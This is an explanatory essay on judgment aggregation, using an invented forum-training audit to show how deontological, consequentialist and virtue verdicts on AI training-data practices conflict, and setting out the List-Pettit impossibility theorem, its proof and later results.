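# Judgment aggregation and ethical risk scores for AI training data

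## What is the problem in combining moral verdicts?

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine several judges' yes-or-no views on connected questions into one consistent set of views. It began with a puzzle that legal scholars noticed in courts with more than one judge, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since developed a general theory from it. The judges are usually people, such as the members of a jury, board or expert panel, but they can also stand for moral theories. The question is then what to do when several serious moral theories disagree about a case that somebody has to decide.

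Suppose a company wants to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on fifteen years of posts from a public internet forum. It announces the plan on the forum, explains it in plain language, and runs a filter that removes email addresses and phone numbers. Every author has sixty days to opt out by telling the company not to use their posts, and the company treats silence as agreement. Before training starts, the company asks an outside auditor for a single ethical answer, either a verdict (acceptable or not) or a number that expresses the risk.

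The company and the forum are invented, but people do disagree about such plans. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) quotes a complaint from a social media user who had just learned that two years of comments and posts on a platform had been used to train models, and who asked, "is there any way to opt out of this?" In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI whether companies should be free to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour; among the practitioners, 64% were against and 31% in favour. The respondents were volunteers recruited through mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole population, but the gap between the two groups is wide.

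### Three frameworks

A framework, in what follows, is one of the moral theories whose verdicts the auditor has to combine. Three matter most here.

Deontologists judge choices by duties and rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that in the most familiar forms of deontology, some choices are wrong however good their effects. One influential version forbids using another person's body, labour or talent without their consent. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) traces the demand for informed consent in dataset collection to deontological reasoning.

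Consequentialism is the view that "normative properties depend only on consequences" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Consequentialism*). For a classic utilitarian, the best-known kind of consequentialist, breaking a promise is wrong only because of how it affects people, not because a promise was made.

Virtue ethics starts from character. Its adherents ask what an honest, just or kind person would do, and they expect such a person to have practical wisdom, the ability, usually gained through experience, to see which features of a situation matter most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) compares this approach with utilitarianism and deontology using the case of someone who plainly needs help. A utilitarian would help because helping produces the most well-being, a deontologist because a moral rule such as the golden rule calls for it, and a virtue ethicist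 because it is the charitable thing to do. All three agree in this case, but combining their verdicts becomes a problem when their different reasons lead to different answers.

The auditor could avoid this problem by using one framework and dropping the other two. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) cites a survey of philosophers in which 32% favoured consequentialism, 31% deontology and 37% virtue ethics, so any choice would set aside the view of roughly two thirds of them. The survey does not show which theory is true, but it suggests that an auditor who relied on only one would struggle to justify that choice to everyone else.

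### The forum case as three questions

To get comparable answers, the auditor puts the same three propositions to each framework. A proposition is a statement that one can accept or reject, and a judgment is a yes-or-no verdict on it, with no degrees in between. The propositions are:

- P: permission is adequate.
- Q: harm is contained.
- R: the practice is acceptable.

The company has also stated the standard that R holds exactly when P and Q both hold. P and Q are therefore the premises, the propositions that serve as reasons, and R is the conclusion they determine.

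Each framework has a judge, an imaginary person who reasons only from that framework but applies the company's standard, as a court applies a statute even if its members would have written it differently. A consequentialist who might otherwise approve of a practice with poor permission and excellent effects therefore cannot do so under the standard. The judges answer as follows.

| Judge | P: permission is adequate | Q: harm is contained | R: the practice is acceptable |
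|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No | Yes | No |
| Consequentialist | Yes | No | No |
| Virtue | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These answers are part of the construction. Other adherents of the same frameworks could answer differently, but each answer is a position that somebody could reasonably hold.

The deontological judge rejects P because she accepts only explicit permission, and an author who left the forum in 2015 and never saw the notice has not agreed to anything. Research on opt-outs gives her some support. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that rights holders cannot track down every copy of their work online, and that an opt-out achieves nothing once a model has trained on it. The forum's operator cannot agree on the authors' behalf either, since website maintainers often do not own the material on their sites, as *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025)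 found for web-scraped image-and-text datasets. That paper recommends asking for consent in advance. Even an opt-out may not record an author's decision, because it may be a default setting that the author never touched. According to *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), one dominant platform's default accounts for about three quarters of the opt-outs on lists of Czech and Slovak websites. This finding bears on the case only indirectly, since those signals cover whole sites and the imaginary company deals with authors one by one.

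Her yes on Q may look odd next to this, but it reflects the sharp line many deontologists draw between harm a person intends and harm they merely foresee or risk. The company intends no harm and has taken precautions against the harm it can foresee, which is enough on her reading of "contained".

The consequentialist accepts P because she cares about permission only for its effects. An opt-out lets the authors who object most withdraw, while writing to every account would cost a great deal and bring few replies, since many accounts are long abandoned. She rejects Q because models can reproduce posts and displace the people who wrote them.

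Her first ground has experimental support. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from web text, gave a model the words that preceded each one in the original document, and checked whether it continued with the exact string. Pythia-6.9b reproduced 13.6% of them, and the smallest model in the same family reproduced 2.7%. Memorisation rose with model size and length of training. The company's filter should catch many such strings, but it will not catch a distinctive story about an illness or a divorce, and a model that can memorise a phone number can presumably memorise some of those stories too.

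The evidence on displacement is more mixed. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Basic questions made up about a third of the total before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and about 7% three years later. The decline in easy questions was almost entirely in topics the site already covered extensively, as one would expect if people now ask a model those questions. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities that offer practical advice with 90 hobby communities over the same months and ruled out any fall in posting larger than 3.4%. When they repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found that the communities were already diverging at rates as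 large as the effects in earlier studies. So the consequentialist's second ground is fairly strong if the forum is about programming and weak if it resembles Reddit's advice pages. Better data could change her mind about Q, but no such data would change the deontological judge's mind about P.

The virtue judge accepts all three propositions. She accepts P because a company that tells people what it intends, in words they can follow, and then respects their refusals is acting honestly and considerately. She accepts Q because the filter and the waiting period are the sort of care she would expect from a prudent developer, and R follows. She is judging the practice and not the company's character since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, it would be reckless to attribute a virtue to anyone on the basis of a single action. Some virtue ethicists look at the agent's actual motives,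 while others look at what a virtuously motivated agent would do. This judge takes the second view. A colleague who took the first, and who suspected that the company only wanted to save on licence fees, might well answer no.

### From three rows to one

*Judgment aggregation* (List 2012) defines the remaining terms. The agenda is the set of propositions the judges must decide on, together with their negations. Here it contains P, Q, R, not-P, not-Q and not-R. A profile lists all the judges' judgments in one case, so the table above is a profile. An aggregation rule takes any admissible profile and returns one collective set of judgments. Everyday agendas often have the same structure as the forum case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the example of a university hiring committee that decides on a candidate by looking at her teaching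 and research.

Under the company's standard, a judge can answer consistently in only four ways: yes to P, Q and R, or no to R and to P, Q or both. Three judges with four options each make 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles, and an aggregation rule must give a collective answer for each of them. If that answer must also be one of the four consistent ones, there are 4<sup>64</sup> different rules, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Many consistent rules therefore exist, but it is difficult to find one that anybody would want to use.

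A score is a number computed from the answers by a fixed formula, often by adding up points given to each answer. Unlike a judgment, it comes in degrees.

### Why auditors and regulators want a single score

With only nine answers, the auditor could hand over the table. But a real audit may involve dozens of questions, and a regulator may have hundreds of training-data practices to review, each with its own table.

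The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the same temptation in ranking countries. A composite indicator is an index that combines many measures. According to the handbook, people find one index easier to interpret than a long list of measures and can use it to follow progress over time. A single index also helps officials communicate with the public and promotes accountability. These advantages would carry over to training data. With one number per practice, a regulator could decide which developer to inspect first, and a company could show that this year's plan is better than last year's.

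Khan and Prithula (2025) give a further reason in *Ethical Risk Assessment of the Data Harnessing Process of LLM*: without measurement, ethical quality remains an aspiration rather than standard practice. They propose an Ethical Risk Score (ERS). A human auditor answers fixed questions, and a formula turns the answers into one number, which is higher when the ethical concerns are greater. Their technical model is the CVSS, a scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

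The European Commission's handbook also describes drawbacks. An index can disguise a serious failing in one dimension, and the choice of weights can become a political dispute. The handbook quotes a description of two camps, the "aggregators", who think a bottom line captures something real and gets policymakers' attention, and the "non-aggregators", who would stop at the list of separate measures because they regard any weighting as arbitrary. The forum case illustrates the second camp's worry. A middling score might come from poor permission and well-contained harm, or from the reverse. The company could not tell from the score alone whether it ought to go back and ask the authors, as in the first situation, or change how it filters the posts or trains the model, as in the second.

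### Two demands on the result

Whether the auditor reports a verdict or a number, the company can fairly expect the method to meet two kinds of conditions. List distinguishes conditions on a rule's output from conditions on its responsiveness.

The output should be consistent. If the auditor's report accepted P and Q but rejected R, the company would learn that it had met both parts of its standard but failed the standard as a whole, and it would not know what to fix.

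The result should also respond to what each framework's judge thinks. An auditor could guarantee consistency by always copying the virtue judge's answers, which would make that judge a dictator, or by answering "no, no, no" to every plan, which would ignore all three judges. Responsiveness in a fuller sense means giving the judges equal weight and basing the collective answer to each question, such as permission, on their answers to that question.

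Both demands seem reasonable. The obvious way to meet them is to take a majority vote on each proposition separately, but this can produce inconsistent answers even when every judge is consistent. In 2002, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that no rule can meet both demands in every case, given a few modest conditions that make the demands precise.

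## How do the three frameworks judge ways of obtaining training data?

The invented forum company tells its authors what it plans and gives them sixty days to refuse. Real developers have often done less to inform authors or let them refuse, and occasionally more. Four training-data practices show the range: copying books from pirate libraries, scraping websites whose owners have signalled refusal, using customers' conversations unless the customers opt out, and training only on licensed or public-domain text. Deontologists have written directly about practices like these. The consequentialist arguments come mostly from copyright policy, and virtue ethicists have written little about data sourcing, so some of the consequentialist verdicts and most of the virtue-based ones are derived from the theory.

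### The practices in late 2026

The best-documented use of pirate libraries is by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in 2024. In the summer of 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The company settled, and another federal judge gave final approval in July 2026. AP (2026) put the total at $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of November 23. The case shows how much using pirate libraries can cost a developer, but it does much less to settle whether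 developers may train on books they obtained lawfully, since only one trial court ruled on that point.

Website owners usually signal refusal through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) may visit which parts of a site. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three large collections of training text. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that fully barred at least one crawler associated with AI. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%, and among the largest and best-maintained sites it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The increase is partly due to OpenAI and Google introducing separately named AI crawlers in 2023, which owners could not have barred by name earlier. Many owners also restrict crawling in their terms of service, which often contradict their own robots.txt files.

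*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* cites recent studies in which the people collecting data frequently failed to check opt-out signals, ignored them or deliberately got around them. The European Commission has consulted on which signals should count. According to the law firm CMS, the Commission intends to publish an agreed list of opt-out protocols and update it at least every two years.

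OpenAI currently trains ChatGPT on individual customers' conversations by default, including those on the free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its help page *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* Opting out protects only new conversations. Data sharing is off by default for business and education customers. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reported that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six large American developers as they stood in May 2025. All six appeared to train on chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely, and some offered no opt-out.

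A few developers try to avoid copyright problems. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) presents a collection of training text meant to be free of them, unlike widely used collections such as C4 and The Pile, which contain large amounts of copyrighted material. A label does not guarantee this, however, and the same paper criticises another project because even a cursory look at its dataset turned up a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed text. Training only on licensed or public-domain text is probably closest to what most of Loakman and Lin's respondents wanted, but Alsup's ruling gives American developers little legal reason to limit themselves to it. Larger companies do buy licences, but King and colleagues say they did so after scraping nearly all the English text they could find.

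Outsiders can often only guess which of these practices a developer used for a particular model, but the EU's AI Act now makes it somewhat easier to find out. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' machine-readable refusals. The Commission's template for the summary, published in July 2025, has separate parts for public datasets, licensed data, scraped data and user data. For scraped text, developers must list the top tenth of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small firms, but they need not list individual works. An auditor can therefore learn from a summary roughly where the text came from, but not whether the people who wrote it agreed to its use. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), the duties cover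 models placed on the EU market from 2 August 2025, and developers of earlier models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The paper also found no generally applicable way for authors to obtain redress for training that was finished before such rules took effect.

### Duties of property and consent

The philosopher Trystan Goetze gives the most developed argument from duty. In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024) argues that developers of image generators take artists' labour, and extends the conclusion to text, video and anything else people create. Goetze sets aside most of the other things artists could mean when they call AI training theft. Training is not like a museum robbery, because nobody has lost an original, and it is not mainly plagiarism, because image generators reproduce particular works only occasionally.

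The argument starts from John Locke's theory of property, which holds that people own themselves and therefore their labour, so they own what they make by working on materials they were free to use. Writers and painters work with language, ideas and shared techniques, which nobody owns, so they own the result. A developer who trains on that result without permission is like someone who steals a farmer's grain and bakes a cake with it, and who does not own the cake despite the work of baking it.

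Human artists also learn from other people's work without asking, so if learning from a painting without permission is theft, nearly all art is theft. Goetze answers this objection by turning from Locke to Immanuel Kant, who held that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means to one's own ends. Artists who share their work know and generally accept that other artists will learn from it. No such understanding covered companies that collect billions of images to build a commercial product, so the companies had to ask the artists for permission, but they didn't.

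This is a good answer for work posted before about 2022, but less clearly so for work posted today, when many people who publish online know that somebody may train on it. If an established expectation can stand in for explicit consent, developers could in principle acquire permission just by training on people's work until everyone expected it. Goetze would presumably reply that people can know about a practice and be resigned to it without accepting it. That seems right, but the argument then depends on whether authors accept the convention, which is harder to establish than whether they know about it.

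Deontologists can disagree even about licensing text, the most careful of the four practices, because property and consent are different grounds for judging it. The two usually lead to the same verdict, but *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* points out that many working authors do not own the copyright in their books because they transferred it to a publisher. On a Lockean view, owners can sell what they own, so a licence from the publisher is enough. On a view that requires the author's own agreement, that licence is not enough, because a novelist who signed a contract in 1995 has not agreed to AI training.

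They can also disagree about why pirate libraries are wrong. In a 1785 essay on unauthorised book publishing, Kant objected that the pirate makes an author speak to the public without the author's authority. The operators of a pirate library do this, but a developer who trains on their copies does not publish anything at that stage. Most Kantians would still condemn the developer for knowingly taking advantage of the pirates' wrong and never asking the authors, though they would need something like Goetze's argument about mere means.

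*Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) discusses the strongest property argument for websites that signal refusal, in which James McIntyre compares a website with an art gallery. A gallery owner may forbid photography and still let visitors look at the paintings and learn from them. A website owner may likewise bar training crawlers and still welcome human readers. The argument avoids the "all art is theft" problem because the owner restricts a copying technology without restricting learning.

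Bozenhard objects that McIntyre's argument protects the wrong people. The right belongs to whoever runs the site, and most artists have no power over the platforms they need for an audience. Meta, for example, trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. Under McIntyre's argument, Meta would have the right to keep other companies' crawlers away from those posts, but the people who wrote them would have no protection from Meta. An auditor who relied on the argument would have to treat a robots.txt file as the site owner's refusal and find out separately what the authors wanted.

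The argument against training on chats by default is simpler. King and colleagues cite the data-protection principle that consumers must knowingly assent to the collection and use of their data. Someone who has never opened the settings menu has not knowingly assented, and a young child probably could not. ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers start with the same setting as free users, which makes it less convincing to defend the default by saying that users are entitled to trade their conversations, as their own property, for a free service.

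### Consequences of an act and of a rule

Consequentialists judge a practice by its effects on everyone, and the published arguments about those effects conflict. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* argues for restriction because news publishers may lose advertising revenue when a chatbot paraphrases their articles, and AI trained on people's work may wholly or partly displace millions of workers. It proposes a new right for copyright holders over AI training. *Copyright and AI in the UK opting-in or opting-out?* argues against opt-outs, which it describes as technically difficult, costly and a barrier to new companies. Longpre and colleagues add that if developers respected every refusal, their training text would become less varied and less up to date, which would hurt academic and non-commercial researchers as well as large companies.

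One can make these points without being a consequentialist, and a consequentialist could accept all of them and still be unsure how the consequences add up. Consequentialists also disagree among themselves in a way that better evidence would not resolve. Act consequentialists judge each act by its own consequences, while rule consequentialists judge acts by the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them.

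Suppose a developer's crawler reaches a gardening site whose owner has barred it in the site's robots.txt file. Copying the site would improve the model slightly, and the owner would probably never notice. An act consequentialist may well conclude that the developer should copy it. A rule consequentialist would ask what happens when all developers reason like this. Owners who find that nobody obeys robots.txt have a motive to put their pages behind logins or use technical tricks against crawlers, which makes the web worse for search engines, archivists and ordinary readers. Longpre and colleagues note that crawlers that respect the file discourage such tactics. An act consequentialist can count these effects too, but only the small part that this one visit causes.

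Pirated books divide the two camps in much the same way. One more copy of one novel costs its author at most one sale, and may make the model a little better for millions of people. But if everyone copied freely, there would be no market for training licences and perhaps less reason to write. The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement changes this calculation less than its size suggests, because the money passes from the company to authors and publishers, so most of it is not a loss from an impartial point of view. It matters to a consequentialist mainly as a deterrent to the next developer.

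OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* defends training on chatbot conversations by its good consequences, saying that the data makes models more accurate, better at solving users' problems and safer. King and colleagues describe the risks. People tell chatbots about their health and upload private files, and some companies keep these records indefinitely. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on how well developers strip personal details before training, how often models repeat what they have learned, and how many people would stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew their conversations were used for training. Without those figures, neither kind of consequentialist can reach a firm verdict.

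Consequentialists have less reason to favour licensing than one might expect, because a model trained entirely on licensed text can displace a translator just as effectively as one trained on stolen text. Goetze makes a related point from a theory of justice, arguing that royalties would not repair the damage to artists' opportunities because the speed and scale of the competition would remain. Licensing does pay some of the people who lose out, but it may also leave the field to companies that can afford the fees. *The KL3M Data Project* mentions compulsory licensing as a possible compromise, under which developers could use works without permission if they paid. Many consequentialists would probably like that arrangement, but Kantians who care about consent would object that the central wrong, using works without consent, remains.

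### Getting a verdict from virtue ethics

Virtue ethicists primarily judge people and their characters, and many deny that anyone could write down what virtue requires as a set of rules. John McDowell made the best-known argument for this in 1979. He argued that no matter how carefully someone drafts the rules, following them mechanically will sometimes be plainly a mistake, and it takes a virtuous person's judgment to see when.

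An auditor who wants a yes or no about a practice therefore has to derive it. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading defender of virtue ethics, holds that an act is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. She also accepts rules such as "do what is honest", but applying them takes the same practical wisdom. The verdict on copying books from pirate libraries can therefore depend on who is copying, what they know and what else they could do. A well-funded company that could buy the books but pirates them to save money is acting unjustly by almost anyone's standards. A volunteer building a reading aid for a language in which no shop sells books may be doing what a kind and honest person would do.

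Bozenhard's own proposal comes closest to a published argument of this kind, although it is a theory of responsibility and not of virtue. He argues that human creators bear "inspirational responsibility" for how they use other people's work. We can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer, blame a plagiarist, and ask either of them for reasons. An AI model cannot give reasons or deserve blame, and Bozenhard argues that this difference could justify restricting AI training while leaving human learning free. His emphasis on recognition and respect between creators would appeal to a virtue ethicist. But a model cannot be held responsible whether its developer paid for the training data or stole it, so the argument alone cannot distinguish the four practices. To distinguish them, one has to judge the developers, who are people and can answer for what they do.

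By this standard, ignoring a robots.txt file is usually inconsiderate. The owner has refused in the customary way, and a decent person would want a serious reason, such as preserving evidence of a crime, before going ahead. Training on chats by default is harder to judge because much depends on how open the company is about it. OpenAI explains the practice on its website and lets people opt out. But the setting is labeled "Improve the model for everyone", which describes the benefit but not what happens to users' conversations. A fair-minded person might also wonder why business customers are opted out by default while individuals have to find the setting.

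Virtue ethicists can disagree even about licensing, again over motives. A company that buys licences only because the Anthropic settlement worried its lawyers deserves little credit for its motives, but a virtuous agent would also have paid for licences.

The table gives each framework's most defensible verdict for an ordinary commercial developer. How much weight each verdict deserves is a further question.

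| Training-data practice | Deontological | Consequentialist | Virtue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying books from pirate libraries | Unacceptable | Unacceptable under a general rule; single acts may pass | Unacceptable if the developer could have paid | Agreement against, apart from some act consequentialists |
| Scraping sites that signal refusal | Unacceptable | Probably unacceptable under a general rule; single acts often pass | Unacceptable without a serious reason | Conflict between act consequentialists and the rest |
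| Using customers' conversations by default, with an opt-out | Unacceptable if consent must be knowing; arguable if users can trade their data | Depends on privacy harms that nobody has measured well | Depends on how candid the company is | No determinate answer |
| Training only on licensed or public-domain text | Acceptable on property grounds; doubtful where authors never agreed | Acceptable, though perhaps not the best option | Acceptable, though motives may deserve no credit | Agreement in favour, apart from some Kantians |

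## What did List and Pettit prove?

The theorem grew out of a puzzle about courts. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law she is liable exactly when she had a valid contract with the plaintiff and breached it. The judges see the case differently:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did she breach it? | Is she liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
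| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly to her own findings, but the court can combine the judges' votes in two ways. If it counts the votes on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. If it counts the votes on the contract and on the breach, and then applies the law to the results, the defendant loses. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this conflict the doctrinal paradox. They point out in *The Many as One* that the two methods usually agree, but when they don't, the court's choice of method decides who wins.

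A court that counts votes on liability respects what each judge would have decided alone, while a court that votes on the issues can support its ruling with reasons that a majority accepts. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggested that the judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it. But judges who have already made up their minds about the case can see which method will give them the result they want, and could vote for it for that reason.

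Kornhauser and Sager made up the contract example. According to Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, the real cases they studied were too intricate to look strikingly paradoxical. The puzzle is older than their work. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2009) mentions a similar example that Vacca published in an Italian journal in 1921.

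### From courts to any group that gives reasons

In 2001 Pettit argued that the problem can arise in any group that bases its decisions on reasons, not just in law. In one of his examples, the employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Suppose there are three employees, and each doubts a different point. Two out of three then accept each point, but all three oppose the sacrifice. If the group voted on each point and followed the result, it would give up the pay rise against the wishes of every member.

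Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, add that it can arise over a series of votes. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its earlier decisions support cutting it, but the majority that day may be opposed.

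Some groups can ignore the problem. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, but Patricia thinks the bistro is better and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is close. One majority thinks the quality of the food should decide and another thinks the ribs are better, yet it would be silly to send the group to the rib restaurant when two of the three want the bistro. The friends are only trying to satisfy their preferences and don't have to explain their choice to anyone. An auditor is more like a court, because the forum company will want to know why its plan passed or failed.

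The forum case has the same structure as the contract case. Here are the three judges' answers again, with the majority's answers added:

| Judge | P: permission is adequate | Q: harm is contained | R: the practice is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No | Yes | No |
| Consequentialist | Yes | No | No |
| Virtue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the plan, a combination of views that the company's standard does not allow and that no single judge holds.

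List and Pettit reformulated the puzzle before they generalised it. Kornhauser and Sager saw the paradox as a conflict between two ways of voting. List and Pettit instead asked whether the whole set of majority judgments was consistent. Answering this does not require saying which propositions are premises and which is the conclusion, and the same question can be asked about any other rule. Mongin thinks the change also loses something, because lawyers treat issues differently from verdicts and a court normally applies the law without voting on it. His second point matters for the later theorems.

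### The theorem

Majority voting fails in the forum case, but perhaps a better rule would succeed. List and Pettit showed that no rule can, if it has to meet four conditions. They assume at least two judges and an agenda that contains at least two separate propositions P and Q, their conjunction "P and Q", and the negation of that conjunction. The agenda also contains the negation of everything else in it. The forum agenda qualifies, because the company's standard makes R equivalent to "P and Q". The conditions are:

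- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every profile in which each judge's own judgments are complete, consistent and include what they logically imply.
- Anonymity: if the judges swap their sets of judgments among themselves, the result stays the same.
- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on which judges accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition and in every profile.
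- Collective rationality: the result contains each proposition or its negation, never contains both, and includes every proposition on the agenda that follows from the others it contains.

The theorem is that no aggregation rule satisfies all four.

Any three of the conditions are compatible. Majority voting with three judges satisfies the first three but violates collective rationality, as the forum table shows. An auditor who always copies the virtue judge violates only anonymity. An auditor who answers "no, no, no" to every plan violates only systematicity, because she accepts not-P and rejects P even when the judges who support P in one case are the same ones who support not-P in another.

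Universal domain requires a rule to work for every possible profile, so the theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee. It does not imply that most audits will end in contradiction. In the forum case, majority voting gives an inconsistent result in only 6 of the 64 possible profiles. These are the six ways to order the rows of the table above, with one judge accepting both premises, another only P, and the third only Q. How often such profiles occur in practice depends on how the frameworks' views are related, but an auditor who commits to a rule in advance cannot be sure she will never meet one.

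### The proof

The proof, which is List's work, is short. Suppose some rule satisfies all four conditions.

Systematicity means that the group's decision on a proposition depends only on which judges support it. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who those judges are, so only their number counts. Therefore, if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or reject both, even if the supporters are different people.

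Take an even number of judges first, and let half of them accept P and the other half accept not-P. Universal domain allows this. P and not-P now have equally many supporters, so the group accepts both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. (List and Pettit split the judges over "P and Q" instead, but the idea is the same.)

If this were the whole proof, the theorem would only be about ties, and one could avoid it by adding a judge. The odd case needs a different profile. Let n be the number of judges, an odd number of at least 3, and divide them as follows:

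| Number of judges | P | Q | P and Q | Not-(P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (n − 1)/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| (n − 3)/2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Supporters | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n − 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

The four groups add up to n, and each judge is consistent. P has (n − 1)/2 + 1 = (n + 1)/2 supporters, and so does Q. Not-(P and Q) has 1 + 1 + (n − 3)/2 supporters, which is also (n + 1)/2. The judges therefore collectively accept all three propositions or none.

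If the group accepts all three, then it accepts both P and Q, so it must also accept "P and Q". This contradicts the negation of "P and Q", which it has also accepted. If the group accepts none of the three, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, which are not-P, not-Q and "P and Q". But "P and Q" implies P, so the group must accept P as well as not-P. Both possibilities end in contradiction, so there is no such rule.

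With n = 3, the first group has one member and the last has none, so one judge accepts both premises, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q, exactly as in the forum table. An anonymous and systematic rule for three judges just specifies which numbers of supporters (0, 1, 2 or 3) lead to acceptance, so there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 such rules. All 16 fail in the forum case, including majority voting, unanimity and bizarre rules such as accepting a proposition when exactly one judge supports it.

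Systematicity is the most doubtful of the four conditions. List and Pettit defend it as a way of treating propositions even-handedly, though they admit that it is more controversial than the others. Mongin objects that it has no moral standing of its own, because it ignores what the propositions mean. His objection is convincing in the forum case. An auditor might reasonably want stronger support for judging a plan acceptable than for judging it not acceptable, and systematicity rules this out. If the theorem depended on systematicity, an auditor could reject that condition and no longer worry about the theorem.

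### What later theorems added

Systematicity requires independence, meaning that the group's view on permission depends only on the judges' views on permission. It also requires that every proposition be treated the same way. Later theorists showed that this second requirement is often unnecessary, and that a much weaker condition can replace anonymity.

In 2006 Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees kept systematicity but dropped anonymity. They found that, for the same agendas, the only rules that meet the remaining conditions are dictatorships, which always copy the same judge. An auditor therefore can't avoid the impossibility result by weighting the frameworks unequally, unless one framework has complete control.

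Pauly and van Hees, and separately Franz Dietrich, then weakened systematicity to independence. Their results require richer agendas and allow one more kind of rule, the constant rule, which gives the same result whatever the judges think. To illustrate Dietrich's version with the forum case, suppose the auditor asks the judges to vote separately on four full descriptions of the plan: good permission and contained harm, good permission only, contained harm only, or neither. Each of the three judges accepts a different description, so a majority rejects each of the four, although one must be true. Dietrich proved that any rule that decides on such descriptions one at a time, and always gives a complete and consistent result, is either a dictatorship or constant.

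These results left open exactly which agendas lead to impossibility. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe began to answer that question in 2002, and Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman gave the now standard answer in a paper published in 2010. The following table summarises the results, which List and Mongin both set out. All the results assume universal domain and collective rationality.

| Theorem | Further conditions on the rule | Agenda | What remains |
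|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit | Anonymity, systematicity | Contains P, Q and "P and Q" | Nothing |
| Pauly and van Hees | Systematicity | Contains P, Q and "P and Q" | Dictatorships |
| Pauly and van Hees; Dietrich | Independence | Contains further combinations of P, Q and their negations | Dictatorships and constant rules |
| Nehring and Puppe | Independence, unanimity condition, monotonicity | Path-connected | Dictatorships |
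| Dokow and Holzman | Independence, unanimity condition | Path-connected and even-number-negatable | Dictatorships |

Unanimity requires the group to accept whatever every judge accepts. Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never causes the group to drop it. If there are at least three judges, the agenda conditions in the last two rows are necessary as well as sufficient, so any agenda that doesn't meet them allows some rule that is not a dictatorship.

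An agenda is path-connected if a chain of implications leads from any proposition in it to any other. Each step may use other propositions on the agenda as assumptions. These must be compatible with the step's starting proposition and with the negation of its conclusion, so that the assumptions alone can't establish the implication. For example, P leads to R if one assumes Q.

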